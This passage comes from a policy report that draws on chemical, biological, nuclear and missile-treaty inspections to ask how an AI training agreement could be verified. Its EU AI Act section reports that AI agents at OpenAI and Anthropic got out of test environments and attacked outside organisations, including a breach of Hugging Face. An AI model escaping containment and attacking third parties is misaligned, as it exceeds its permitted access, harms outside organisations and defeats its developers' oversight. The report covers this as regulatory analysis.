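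The usefulness of inspections was already in doubt. The Cato Institute's *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention* argued that medical research and weapons research differ largely in intent. It predicted that a cheating government would keep its weapons work away from known drug plants or declare the relevant rooms confidential. Chemical inspectors face this problem too, but a useful chemical arsenal normally requires far more material than a biological one, so the equipment and quantities at a plant reveal more.

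The US government also had its own biodefence secrets to protect. Scientists who develop defences against a disease may need to study how an enemy would use it, and their work can look like preparation for an attack. An inspector could learn where the defences were weak. The government was also running secret biodefence projects that it had not disclosed to other members of the convention. These concerns would have remained even if the government had owned Pfizer.

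American officials had other objections, including the protocol's possible effects on export controls. Ward (2004), in *The BWC Protocol*, argues that the negotiations would have failed even if the United States had stayed, because some countries had wanted to weaken the convention all along. If Ward is right, neither the companies nor American biodefence was solely responsible for the failure.

The government's own doubts probably mattered more than the companies' fears. The same drug and biotechnology associations had backed the chemical treaty four years earlier, so they could accept foreign inspectors on suitable terms. An administration that wanted the protocol could have held more trials and bargained over routine visits, perhaps dropping them at the most sensitive plants. That might still have failed, because companies that disliked the result could have lobbied the Senate to reject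 it. The industry narrowed what Putnam calls the American win-set, the range of agreements that could be ratified at home, but the government did not want most of the agreements still in that range.

### How much of this would work for AI companies

The chemical treaty shows that a country can make checkable promises about facilities it does not own. More than 5,000 facilities, most of them private, are open to foreign inspectors because their governments passed laws and set up national authorities. The biological case shows that inspections of private companies can fail politically, but it gives little reason to think nationalization would have prevented this. Two cases cannot settle the question for AI, especially since the superpowers were already willing to give up their chemical weapons, which made the chemical treaty easier to negotiate.

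AI companies resemble drug companies more than bulk chemical producers in some respects. A thief who copies a model's weights has the finished product, much as a competitor who steals a microbe can grow more of it. Some AI companies also do classified government work, so a data centre may hold both commercial and military secrets. Inspectors can avoid some of these problems by counting chips and monitoring power without looking at the weights. An agreement to restrict particular capabilities or research methods would be harder to check this way, because inspectors would have to examine the models much more closely.

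A national authority would be the easiest part of the chemical weapons regime to copy for AI. Britain's authority deals with far more chemical organisations than an AI authority would have frontier developers, at least if the agreement did not also cover small groups of chips. The AI authority could collect chip counts from data centre owners and training records from developers, then investigate any discrepancies between the two before they became a dispute between governments.

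Occasional visits would also be feasible. The OPCW used 2,223 inspector-days on industry in 2024. The same effort could give each of the 99 large data centres on Epoch AI's list one visit of about 22 inspector-days a year. But the largest sites would need inspectors there permanently. Keeping three inspectors on duty at every site all year would take about 108,000 inspector-days, nearly 49 times as many, unless monitoring equipment could replace some of the inspectors.

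Companies and governments could hold trial inspections before they agree on a treaty or finish the inspection equipment. A cloud company could let a mock inspection team count its chips, inspect its power records and try to confirm the size of a training run, while the company's engineers noted every secret the team learned. The evaluators embedded at Anthropic are already testing how much access an AI company can give outsiders. A trial for an international agreement would need people to play a hostile government, because the company would worry most about what such a government could do with the information.

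## Nuclear safeguards in commercial plants

Nuclear inspectors return to large plants every year, while chemical inspectors, at the 2024 rate, would reach an ordinary plant about once every 30 years. Nuclear inspectors also leave cameras and seals in place between visits. In 2025 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carried out nearly 3,000 field checks in 191 states, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). It also collected nearly 1,000 samples, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, bought more than 2,800 satellite images and checked more than 24,000 seals. The IAEA said its checks in 2024 covered over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. Companies run many of these sites, and some of those companies have trade secrets that could help a country build nuclear weapons.

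### The state signs and the company keeps the books

Countries that join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire any. Each must also sign a safeguards agreement with the IAEA covering all its nuclear material in peaceful use, with exclusions such as fuel for naval reactors. The treaty does not require this of the United States, Russia, China, Britain or France, although all five have offered some civilian plants for inspection. This weakens the comparison with AI, because most inspected countries had agreed to do without nuclear weapons altogether, whereas the United States and China would be limiting a technology that both are building.

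A company that runs a nuclear plant answers to its own government. In Britain, regulations from 2019 require operators to keep proper accounts of their nuclear material, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) inspects them. ONR's *Capenhurst Works (UUK)* (2026) describes a visit that April to a site belonging to Urenco, which enriches uranium for power stations. The inspectors checked whether the plant's accounting plan adequately covered the structure, training and resilience of the team that keeps the accounts, and rated it green.

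Plant staff weigh and measure the nuclear material, and the government reports the figures to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA then audits the records, weighs some of the containers itself and sends samples to a laboratory.

### Why the books never quite balance

About once a year, the operator measures everything on site. Inspectors can then calculate the material unaccounted for:

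opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

Suppose a plant starts the year with 40 kg of plutonium, receives 1,000 kg, ships 990 kg and ends with 47 kg. It should have 50 kg, so 3 kg is unaccounted for. Someone may have stolen it, but some plutonium also sticks to pipes or ends up in waste. Every measurement is also slightly wrong, so the figure can even be negative.

The IAEA compares possible losses with a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material from which someone might be able to make a first nuclear weapon. This is 8 kg for plutonium. For uranium, it depends on the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. *Safeguards at Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* (Boyer, 2014) gives 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20% uranium-235, and 75 kg for uranium below that level. The agency wants to detect the loss of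 a significant quantity within a month for fresh highly enriched uranium and within a year for low-enriched uranium.

If the plant's measurement uncertainty is 0.5% of the 1,000 kg it handles, and that 5 kg is one standard deviation, the books would be out by 5 kg or less in about two-thirds of years when nothing was taken. The IAEA normally sets its alarm at three standard deviations, according to *Defining the Needs for Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants Advanced Safeguards* (Boyer, Erpenbeck and colleagues, 2010). That is 15 kg here, so if someone took 8 kg, the alarm would go off only about 8% of the time, assuming normally distributed errors.

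Inspectors could lower the alarm threshold to 8 kg. They would then catch half of 8 kg thefts, but would also raise a false alarm in about one out of every 18 years without a theft. To catch 95% of such thefts with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the plant would have to cut its uncertainty to about 2.4 kg. This gets harder as plants grow, because a plant eight times as large with the same percentage error would have an uncertainty of 40 kg.

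Uranium enrichment plants have the same problem. Boyer and colleagues modelled one about the size of Urenco's plant at Gronau in Germany and assumed an error of only 0.2%. The standard deviation was 76 kg of uranium-235 a year, about one significant quantity. For a plant three times as large, it was nearly three significant quantities.

The operator could also falsify the records, so inspectors have to measure some containers themselves. One of the model plants fills 708 cylinders a year with enriched uranium, and each cylinder contains about 60 kg of uranium-235. Two cylinders together contain more than a significant quantity. If the operator falsified the records for two cylinders, inspectors would have to measure just over 200 randomly chosen cylinders to have an even chance of including at least one of the two.

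The IAEA combines accounting with containment and surveillance. Inspectors put a seal on a container they have measured, and if the seal is intact when they return, they have good reason to think the contents are unchanged. Cameras record whether anyone moved the container. A seal makes theft harder to hide and saves inspectors from measuring everything again, though it does not prevent theft. Seals are less useful when uranium is flowing through thousands of machines whose design is secret.

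### The argument over Urenco's centrifuges

Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany signed the Treaty of Almelo in 1970 to develop gas centrifuges together, and founded Urenco the following year (Urenco, 2025). The company sells enrichment commercially, though the British and Dutch governments each own a third of it. Two German energy companies own the rest.

A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the slightly heavier atoms drift outwards, leaving the gas near the centre a little richer in uranium-235. One centrifuge enriches the gas very little, so engineers connect many in cascades. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, most power stations need 3–5%, and weapons generally use about 90%. According to the figures in Boyer and colleagues' paper, enriching natural uranium to 5% takes over three-quarters of the work needed to reach 90%, and the same kind of centrifuge can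 do the rest.

An inspector inside a cascade hall could see whether someone had rearranged the pipes to make weapons material, but might also learn how to build a centrifuge. This was a real danger, since A. Q. Khan had worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco in the 1970s and taken centrifuge designs home to Pakistan, which used them in its weapons program.

Euratom, the European Community's nuclear authority, had inspected Urenco's plants from the beginning, and the IAEA joined it in the late 1970s. In PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, an interview series from an American government laboratory, a former IAEA official remembers inspectors asking to enter the plant at Almelo and being refused. They could work outside the hall, but could not confirm from there that the plant was making only low-enriched uranium.

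In November 1980, six countries with centrifuge technology (Urenco's three founding countries, the United States, Japan and Australia) set up the Hexapartite Safeguards Project to agree with the IAEA and Euratom on how to inspect centrifuge enrichment plants. Menzel, who led the American delegation, describes the aim in *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants* (1984) as credible inspections that protected sensitive information without burdening the operator too much.

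West Germany and Japan disagreed with the United States about what inspectors were supposed to find, in particular whether safeguards should address undeclared material and activities. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands all had to approve the inspection rules for Urenco, and Walker (2017), in *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project*, found in government files released later that they struggled to agree with one another. By late 1981, Britain and West Germany feared that the Dutch would make their own deal with the inspectors for Almelo.

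Walker thought the three-country project had arguably slowed progress at Almelo, which counts against the idea that bringing an industry into one organisation necessarily makes bargaining easier. But Walker also argued that the countries' cooperation was itself valuable for limiting the spread of weapons, and that the eventual compromise was better than a separate Dutch deal would have been.

### Two hours to open the door

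After two and a half years, the project settled on limited-frequency unannounced access. Inspectors could ask at random times to enter a cascade hall, and the operator had to let them in within two hours. Boyer gives the usual frequency as four to twelve times a year at smaller plants. All six governments, including those of the United States and Britain, which already had nuclear weapons, agreed to adopt the approach at their current and future centrifuge plants.

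Two hours is long enough to cover sensitive equipment, but probably not to rebuild a cascade and remove every trace of what it has been making. Inside, inspectors follow negotiated procedures that protect the machines' design. They can look for changes to the pipework and, at some plants, measure the enrichment of gas in the pipes serving a cascade.

Most routine inspection work happens outside the hall. Under the traditional approach, inspectors came every month to check the uranium cylinders going in and out, and the operator had to keep each cylinder on site until they had checked it. This let inspectors do the repetitive measuring without spending much time near the secrets.

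The random visits must be frequent enough to catch a small part of a large plant making weapons material. Boyer's rule of thumb is that a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium takes about 5,000 units of separative work, the standard measure of enrichment effort. A plant with a capacity of a million units a year could do that much work in six months with 1% of its machines. The chance of no visit in those six months would be 14% if random visits averaged four a year, and about 0.2% if they averaged twelve.

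A centrifuge plant leaks minute particles of uranium. If it has made highly enriched uranium, inspectors can find traces afterwards by wiping surfaces with a cloth. A chip that has finished a forbidden training run carries no comparable residue, so AI inspectors who arrived late would need records that the developer could not secretly change.

### Learning more without seeing more

The Hexapartite approach addressed the production of highly enriched uranium and the theft of declared uranium, but not an operator secretly running extra uranium through the plant and removing the extra product. If neither the extra uranium nor its product appeared in the records, the books could still balance.

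The IAEA later added randomised inspections and a "mailbox", in which the operator regularly deposits a declaration of what the plant is doing. The operator does not know when inspectors will come to compare the declaration with the cylinders actually connected. Boyer and colleagues report a successful field trial at Gronau. An AI developer could similarly deposit a daily record of its computing jobs in a form it could not change later. Random inspections would then test whether the record matched the chips' activity, though they would have to be frequent at the largest sites.

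Safeguards have gone further at Georges Besse II, a very large enrichment plant in France that the French company Orano operates with centrifuges from a company Urenco co-owns. *The New Verification Approach Based on Continuous Collection and Analysis of Operational Data* (Vial, Ganzorig et al., 2021) describes a system that collects the weight of uranium cylinders every ten minutes as they empty and fill. If the operator connected an undeclared cylinder, the flows would no longer balance. Inspectors can check the weight and enrichment of every filled cylinder instead of a random sample.

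The inspectorates agreed to the ten-minute limit because more detailed data would reveal more about the centrifuges. They also had to keep malicious code from entering the plant through their own equipment. The IAEA cut its inspection days by 60%, while Euratom kept its effort the same and maintained the system. Inspectors still made unannounced visits to the cascade halls to check that the data were genuine.

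Work on this approach began in 2008, but the IAEA did not start using it until November 2020, twelve years later. An AI agreement could not wait that long if data centres keep growing at their present speed. Madden (2026), in *Viewpoint*, recommends designing safeguards into a nuclear plant from the start, which avoids expensive changes later. For data centres, that would mean putting suitable power meters and network connections into new buildings before there was a treaty to enforce.

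Some objections from the 1980s have persisted. Friend's *URENCO Conference on GCEP Safeguards, held in December 2009* summarises three days of talks among plant operators, inspectors, scientists and governments. Everyone agreed that centrifuge technology must remain a state secret. Some delegates worried that IAEA inspectors, unlike Euratom's, had no security clearance from the host country. Others thought it unfair that about three-quarters of the world's enrichment capacity was outside safeguards, mostly because it was in countries with nuclear weapons.

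Urenco is a commercial company, but its most sensitive secrets are state secrets. Governments might likewise classify a private AI company's methods, so keeping the company private would not guarantee easier inspections, although nationalizing it would give its rivals one more reason to suspect military work.

### Plants that nobody has declared

Some delegates at Urenco's conference argued for a limit on how thoroughly inspectors check a declared plant, because beyond some point a state will build a secret one instead. Iraq's hidden weapons program before 1991 had already exposed the weakness of a system that focused on declared material. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, which countries can adopt alongside their ordinary safeguards agreement, and approved the model text in 1997.

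A country that adopts the protocol declares much more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines, factories that make centrifuge parts, and some research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit places on this longer list, usually with a day's notice, or with as little as two hours' notice if they are already on site. They can also ask to take environmental samples elsewhere, but the protocol does not let them search the whole country. Under the protocol text published by the UK government (2024), the agency must protect commercial and industrial secrets and keep its activities to the minimum needed for the protocol's purpose.

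By 30 June 2025, 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements also had an Additional Protocol in force, according to the IAEA. For 2024, the agency could conclude that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of the 137 states that had both the protocol and a comprehensive agreement. For the others, it had not finished the work needed to rule out undeclared material and activities. This slow progress, nearly three decades after the protocol was created, suggests that an AI agency would need years before it could say much about undeclared data centres.

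Inspectors also still depend on the host government. The IAEA reached a conclusion for Ukraine in 2025 despite the war, as the Australian Embassy in Vienna noted. It could not do so for the material Iran had previously declared, including 440 kg of highly enriched uranium, because Iran would not let inspectors verify it, according to the UK government (2026). The inspectors knew roughly how much material there had been, but not whether it was all still there.

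### What would an AI agency count?

Chips are the closest thing AI has to nuclear material. They are physical, expensive and hard to make, and inspectors can keep accounts of them. If a company starts the year with 100,000 chips, receives 20,000, scraps 5,000 and ends with 114,990, then 10 are missing. Chips can be counted individually rather than estimated from chemical samples, so the count could in principle be exact. In practice, records can be far less accurate, as the chemical industry's shipping records show.

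Material accounting does not work for model weights. If a spy copies a model, the company still has the original, so its opening and closing stocks are the same. The copy can then be copied again. An algorithm is even harder to control, because a researcher can remember it and explain it to someone else. Inspectors could account for every chip and still miss the theft of a model that took tens of thousands of chips several months to train.

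An enrichment plant is a closer comparison for a national AGI project than a store of plutonium, because inspectors know where the machines are and want to know how they have been used. Uranium that goes into a plant has to come out somewhere, so inspectors can detect secret production by weighing cylinders. Computing cannot be accounted for as precisely, and a power meter can only narrow down what a chip did. Inspectors also know how much more work it takes to enrich 5% uranium to weapons grade, but nobody can similarly calculate how much extra training would turn a permitted model into a dangerous one.

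Harack and colleagues accept much of this. They focus on chips because data and algorithms are harder to control, and they think AI agreements that resemble civil nuclear agreements are about as easy to verify. But they consider verifying rules about what a computer may calculate a fundamentally new problem, and would tackle it with special hardware instead of copying nuclear accounting.

### Should there be an IAEA for AI?

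In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for efforts to build superintelligence. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) sets out a more detailed version. Governments would first regulate large training runs at home. An International AI Agency would then help harmonise the national rules, monitor compliance and eventually try out data centre inspections. Countries without an approved system of regulation could not import the most advanced chips.

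Belfield thinks the nuclear comparison is too pessimistic in one way. Each dual-use good on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three companies. The agency could also concentrate on the five to ten biggest AI developers and their partners. It would deal with governments that already supervise their companies, so the proposal does not depend on each country having one state project.

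The argument depends on frontier AI continuing to need enormous amounts of computing power. Belfield says the proposals would be much less attractive if algorithms improved significantly or developers could spread training across many sites. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that both will happen. They still think verification is achievable, but it would have to cover small data centres as well as large ones, so the agency's job would be less like monitoring a few dozen nuclear plants.

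The chip incentive may also be weak for China, where it matters most. The United States would have to offer chips that it currently refuses to sell to China, and China can make some of its own. A smaller country that relies on imported chips would have a stronger reason to accept inspections.

Governments disagree about whether they want an AI agency with the IAEA's powers. In September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. In Shenzhen the following year, Trump repeated the general objection to global regulation. China had proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, but the proposal emphasised sharing the technology and coordinating rules, which would not require inspectors. An agency like the IAEA would require both governments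 to go much further than either has offered.

Belfield also suggests that the United States, its allies and their companies train frontier models together in a joint project, and seek agreements with adversaries last. Belfield thinks this could be more legitimate and less threatening than a purely national project. But it could also run into the same difficulty as Urenco, since the allies would have to agree on which secrets to let inspectors see before they could make China an offer.

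## Security exemptions and the inspection of military sites

The Dutch and West German governments had to let inspectors near Urenco's centrifuges because their safeguards agreements covered all peaceful nuclear activity. A government that moved frontier AI from a company into a state security program might not have to admit inspectors, because most international rules on civilian technology exempt military work, as do the existing AI rules. But American and Soviet inspectors spent years at each other's missile plants and bases under treaties written for that purpose.

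### Uranium for submarines

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty bars most of its members from making nuclear explosives, but not from using nuclear material for other military purposes, such as powering submarines. According to VCDNP (2023), a research centre in Vienna, the committee that negotiated the standard safeguards agreement therefore had to provide for material in such uses, and did so in paragraph 14.

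A country that wants to take uranium out of safeguards for a "non-proscribed military activity" must first tell the IAEA. It must also state that it has not promised to use the uranium only for peaceful purposes and that it will not make weapons with it. The country and the agency then agree on when safeguards will stop and resume. The agency must know the total quantity and composition of the uranium outside safeguards, but its consent "shall not involve any approval or classified knowledge of the military activity".

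No country has used paragraph 14 yet. Australia is likely to be among the first, because it plans to replace its diesel submarines with eight nuclear-powered ones under AUKUS, its partnership with Britain and the United States. The submarines will carry conventional weapons, but their reactors will run on highly enriched uranium. Outside analysts estimate that such a reactor contains around 200 kg, seven or eight times what might be enough for a first bomb. The reactors will arrive sealed and should run for about 30 years without new fuel, so inspectors could not measure the uranium directly during that time.

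The three countries' agreement on naval reactors came into force in January 2025. According to the Australian Embassy in Vienna, it forbids any transfer of nuclear material until Australia has a paragraph 14 arrangement. Talks on that arrangement were still going on in June 2026, according to *Agenda item 11* (Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, 2026). Inspectors had already visited sites connected with the program and taken environmental samples. The partners promised that the IAEA would still be able to confirm that nobody had diverted declared material. Australia is therefore offering more than paragraph 14 requires.

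China has kept the subject on the agenda of the IAEA's Board of Governors, and the partners have called this a waste of the board's time. They say the agency's head will send the finished arrangement to the board for "appropriate action", and the Australian Embassy in Vienna rejected the suggestion that the board would be bypassed. That phrase leaves open whether the board could refuse the arrangement. China, a rival of Australia's allies, distrusts the exemption even though Australia has no nuclear weapons and is cooperating closely with the inspectors.

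A similar clause would be much riskier in an AI agreement. Suppose country A withdrew 50,000 chips for military use and told country B how many there were and how long it would keep them. In a year, those chips could do six training runs at the example cap of 10^26 operations. Uranium in a submarine reactor is hard to use for anything else while the submarine is at sea, and inspectors can measure what comes back. Country A's chips would look the same when they came back, whether they had run logistics software or trained a forbidden model.

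### Exemptions that the government controls

The United States has given itself a broader exemption from nuclear inspections. In 1967, President Johnson offered to accept safeguards on American civilian plants so that countries such as West Germany and Japan would not think the treaty put them at a commercial disadvantage. The United States later signed an Additional Protocol with a national security exclusion that the IAEA's model text does not contain.

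The exclusion covers "activities with direct national security significance to the United States", along with the places and information connected to them. The Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *The Protocol to the Agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2004) explains that the United States has "sole discretion" to decide what qualifies. The United States can leave a site off its declaration and refuse access if inspectors ask to visit it. The committee expected the government to use this power, for example, to stop inspectors from taking samples at current and former weapons sites.

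The United States can also give inspectors restricted access, known as managed access. The committee thought this would suit places where civilian and secret work happen side by side. The American government decides whether to grant managed access or no access, and the IAEA cannot appeal.

This was a reasonable bargain for the nuclear treaty, because the United States was allowed to have nuclear weapons and inspectors therefore had little to discover there. The Senate committee pointed out that since 1993 every inspection under the existing safeguards agreement had been at the US government's request, to check material it no longer needed for defence. But in an agreement to limit American and Chinese AI, each country would most want to inspect the sites that such an exclusion protects.

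A privately owned site could also be closed to inspectors. Under the Pentagon's procurement guidance, *204.470-2 National security exclusion*, program managers are to carry out a security assessment when a contractor says that it has to report an activity under the protocol. A private AI company's classified work could be assessed in the same way. But government ownership would make it easier to exempt a whole site. *22 USC 8161* exempts Defense and Energy Department sites "of direct national security significance" from declaration and inspection under the protocol. If Congress copied that rule into an AI law and gave the national project to either department, officials could exclude its main data centres without assessing each contract.

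For chemical weapons, the exemption exists only in American law. The U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse* allows the president to deny a request to inspect "any facility in the United States" if the inspection might threaten national security. This applies to company factories and army laboratories alike, and the president does not have to offer the inspectors an alternative.

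A refusal by the president would still break the treaty, because under the general rules of state responsibility a country cannot use its own law as an excuse, but this would do little to get inspectors into the site. A private owner has less power than the president to block a challenge inspection, because the government can ask a judge for a search warrant if the owner withholds consent. If the site belonged to a state project, the government would have to overcome its own objection.

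### What Europe can demand from a company

Article 2(3) of the European Union's AI Act exempts AI systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, regardless of the type of entity" involved (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 2*). The Act's introductory notes confirm that the entity can be public or private (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 24*).

The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. A company that sells the same AI system to hospitals and an army remains under the Act for its civilian business, but a system that a state project builds only for security agencies would be exempt. Negotiators added the exemption near the end of their talks. An analysis on Verfassungsblog, a forum for constitutional lawyers, suggests that courts might narrow the exemption and that officials will find it hard to distinguish national security from ordinary public security.

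The European Commission's powers over private providers are now more intrusive than those of any arms inspector mentioned so far. Companies must tell the Commission when they are developing one of the most advanced models. Since 2 August 2026, it has also been able to demand information and access to models, order a provider to reduce risks, fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, or have a model withdrawn, according to its *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. These powers apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based, and the Commission can fine a company just for refusing to answer, as The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* pointed out.

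The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules. Evaluators may ask for a model's weights, its source code and access to the infrastructure that hosts it. They can have every level of access that the company's own employees have. The Commission can also make the company turn off logs that would show what the evaluators were doing. In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening a formal case.

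The Commission has used these powers cautiously so far. During the summer, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments and attacked outside organisations. OpenAI's agent breached Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and Anthropic's model got into three organisations' systems. Both companies voluntarily gave the Commission documents. The Commission's AI Office thought these were insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The requests asked about security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

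It is unclear whether the Act covers the incidents, because it exempts research and both took place during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) therefore treated the inquiry as a test of whether the law applies to models that escape from a test environment. People familiar with the matter said the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risks properly. The Commission could open formal investigations in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), but on 6 December it was officially still assessing the companies' replies.

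If the US government took over both companies and kept their best models for its own agencies, the Commission would lose most of this access. Article 2(3) would not need to be argued, because the Commission's powers depend on a provider offering a model in Europe. If the new project did sell a civilian model there, the Commission could still ask for the weights, but Washington might well withhold the model from Europe rather than hand them over. Diplomats would then have to take up the questions about the summer's incidents.

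The comparison has limits, because the EU is regulating access to its own market, not competing with the United States to build AGI first. China could not expect to see American model weights whether a company or the government owned them. But unlike a state program without customers, a private company that wants European customers has a reason to answer a foreign authority's questions.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, has an AI convention with even broader exemptions. Council of Europe (2026) announced that the EU had ratified it on 15 May. In ordinary matters, the convention is stricter with the state than with private companies, because it applies directly to public authorities but lets governments choose how to address the risks from companies. But governments do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests,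 and it excludes "matters relating to national defence" entirely.

Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the national security clause a "blanket exemption" and notes that it applies no matter who carries out the work. Governments that use the clause must still respect international law and their own democratic institutions. A human rights court might enforce some of these obligations, but that would not give a rival country any way to check what a national AGI project was training.

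### Living outside a missile plant

In December 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. They had destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. Each side also had to be sure that the other was not secretly making more.

This was difficult at Votkinsk, a state missile plant west of the Ural Mountains. The plant had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and was still assembling the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. Their first stages looked alike from the outside, and the missiles left the plant in closed canisters. An American who saw a canister on a railway wagon could not tell which missile it contained.

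The treaty let up to 30 American inspectors stay at Votkinsk permanently, starting in July 1988. They lived next to the plant and watched its exits day and night. They could measure any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile and look inside it if necessary. They could have a canister opened up to eight times a year. They could not go into the plant, so they did not see how Soviet engineers built the SS-25.

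The Americans also installed an X-ray machine to look through the canisters. The Soviets worried that it would reveal too much about a missile still in service, and in March 1990 they moved three missiles out without letting the inspectors scan them. After the Americans protested, the two governments agreed to limit the scan to the part of the missile needed to tell the types apart.

Soviet inspectors had equivalent rights at a plant in Magna, Utah, that belonged to Hercules, a private defence contractor. Hercules had made rocket motors for the Pershing II, one of the American missiles that the treaty banned. The inspectors lived nearby and checked large vehicles leaving the plant, which also made parts for other missiles. They had no more right to see inside than the Americans had at Votkinsk.

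One side was inspecting a state enterprise and the other a private company, under almost the same rules. Ownership seems to have made little difference. The most serious dispute happened at the state plant, Votkinsk, but probably because it was still making a missile that resembled a banned one and Magna was not. Two plants are too few to prove much, especially since Hercules depended on government contracts and could hardly have refused inspection.

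Besides permanent monitoring, each country could make short-notice visits to the other's listed missile sites, up to 20 a year at first, then 15, then 10. All these inspection rights ended on schedule in 2001, after 13 years. The United States left the treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of having built a banned cruise missile after the inspections stopped.

American inspectors stayed at Votkinsk under another treaty, START, until it expired in December 2009. Russia did not want to renew the arrangement, partly because it was still making new missiles there and had no comparable American production line to watch. Under the next treaty, Russia only had to give 48 hours' notice before a new missile left the plant.

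A similar gate at a data centre could count chips going in and out, which would help keep a declaration accurate. The inspectors at Votkinsk could ignore any vehicle too small to hold a missile stage, but a gate could not track AI models in the same way, because a trained model can leave a data centre through a cable.

### Counting warheads without seeing them

New START, which came into force in February 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Twice a year they exchanged lists of their missiles, bombers and launchers, and every missile had its own identification number. Each country could carry out up to 18 inspections a year, with up to ten at bases with deployed weapons and up to eight at other sites, such as storage depots.

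At a missile base, the procedure left the host little time to hide anything. The inspectors flew to an agreed airport and only then named the base they wanted to see. The host had to take them there within 24 hours. The host told them how many warheads each missile at the base carried, and the inspectors picked one missile to check. Staff then opened its nose section, usually with the warheads covered, so that the inspectors could count them without learning what they looked like.

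If 10% of a country's missiles carried more warheads than it declared, and inspectors checked one randomly chosen missile on each of ten visits a year, they would have a 65% chance of finding at least one violation in one year and an 88% chance over two. The country could not easily avoid detection by removing the extra warheads after the inspectors landed, because doing so for many missiles takes much longer than a day, whereas stopping a training run would take minutes.

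New START inspectors had no right to see the laboratories that designed warheads or the buildings that stored spare ones. If the host country said that an object on a missile was not a warhead, inspectors could use a radiation detector to check that it was not nuclear, but they could not use one to study a real warhead. The treaty did not limit shorter-range nuclear weapons. Even so, the United States and Russia carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications about movements and changes in their nuclear forces.

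The inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never restarted. In August 2022, after Western sanctions over the invasion of Ukraine, Russia withdrew its facilities from inspection, saying that travel restrictions kept its own inspectors from working on equal terms. President Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023. He also blamed Western support for Ukraine, including support for attacks on Russian bomber bases. Russia promised to keep to the numerical limits but stopped sending the data, and the United States then withheld its own.

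The treaty allowed one five-year extension, which the two countries had used in 2021, and it expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement. Putin had offered the previous September to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did. Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but on the day the treaty expired he called for a new and better treaty instead of an extension. A few days later, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did, though neither country could still use the treaty to check the other's compliance.

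Both governments owned these weapons and commanded the people who guarded them, so each gave the other the single accountable counterpart that supporters of a national AGI project want. That probably made it easier to organise visits at short notice, but a war in a third country still disrupted the inspections.

### Rules that exempt and treaties that target

Nuclear safeguards and the EU's AI Act mainly concern civilian activity, so negotiators could exempt armed forces without defeating the purpose of either. Governments would probably not have agreed without the exemption. The INF Treaty and New START existed to limit military weapons, so exempting military sites would have left almost nothing to inspect. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers both civilian and military sites. It opens ordinary factories to inspectors, and it required governments to declare their chemical arsenals and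 destroy them while inspectors watched.

Whether a cap on AI training exempts military work may matter more than who owns the developers. If A and B wrote the cap as a safety rule for industry, with the usual security exemption, A could take its best developers out of the agreement by moving them into its defence ministry. Nationalization would then make B's position much worse. If the cap covered all large training runs, including military ones, it would still apply to a state project. Harack and colleagues assumed an agreement of this second kind, which would also cover secret military computing.

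The missile treaties give some reason to think rivals would accept inspections of military sites, but less reason to expect that inspectors would see much. Inspectors at Votkinsk and the missile bases needed to answer a simple question about a large object, and each side got nearly the same access. The United States and China would have to find equally narrow questions about computers that may be doing secret work all day. If only one of them had moved its frontier development into the military, they would also have to decide whether a visit to a commercial data centre was a fair exchange for a visit to a military one.

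The two governments could allow some secret computing if they limited its size. A separate clause of the standard safeguards agreement provides a precedent, since it requires the IAEA to exempt small amounts of nuclear material when a country asks. The limit for plutonium is one kilogram per country, an eighth of the amount that might be enough for a first weapon. In the AI example, A could keep 4,000 H100-equivalents uninspected, which would take about two years to complete a run at the cap. B would still have to check that there were only 4,000, and the allowance would have to shrink as algorithms improved. Either country's armed forces would probably want a far larger allowance.

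## State weapons programs hidden from treaty partners

A country that claims a security exemption admits that it is keeping something from inspectors, but other governments have signed arms control treaties and secretly broken them, usually through programs they owned and ran. If a single state program is easier to monitor than a private industry, these programs should have been hard to hide, yet several lasted about a decade or longer. The Soviet biological weapons program is especially well documented because defectors and internal government papers have revealed how it worked.

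### A civilian agency with a military purpose

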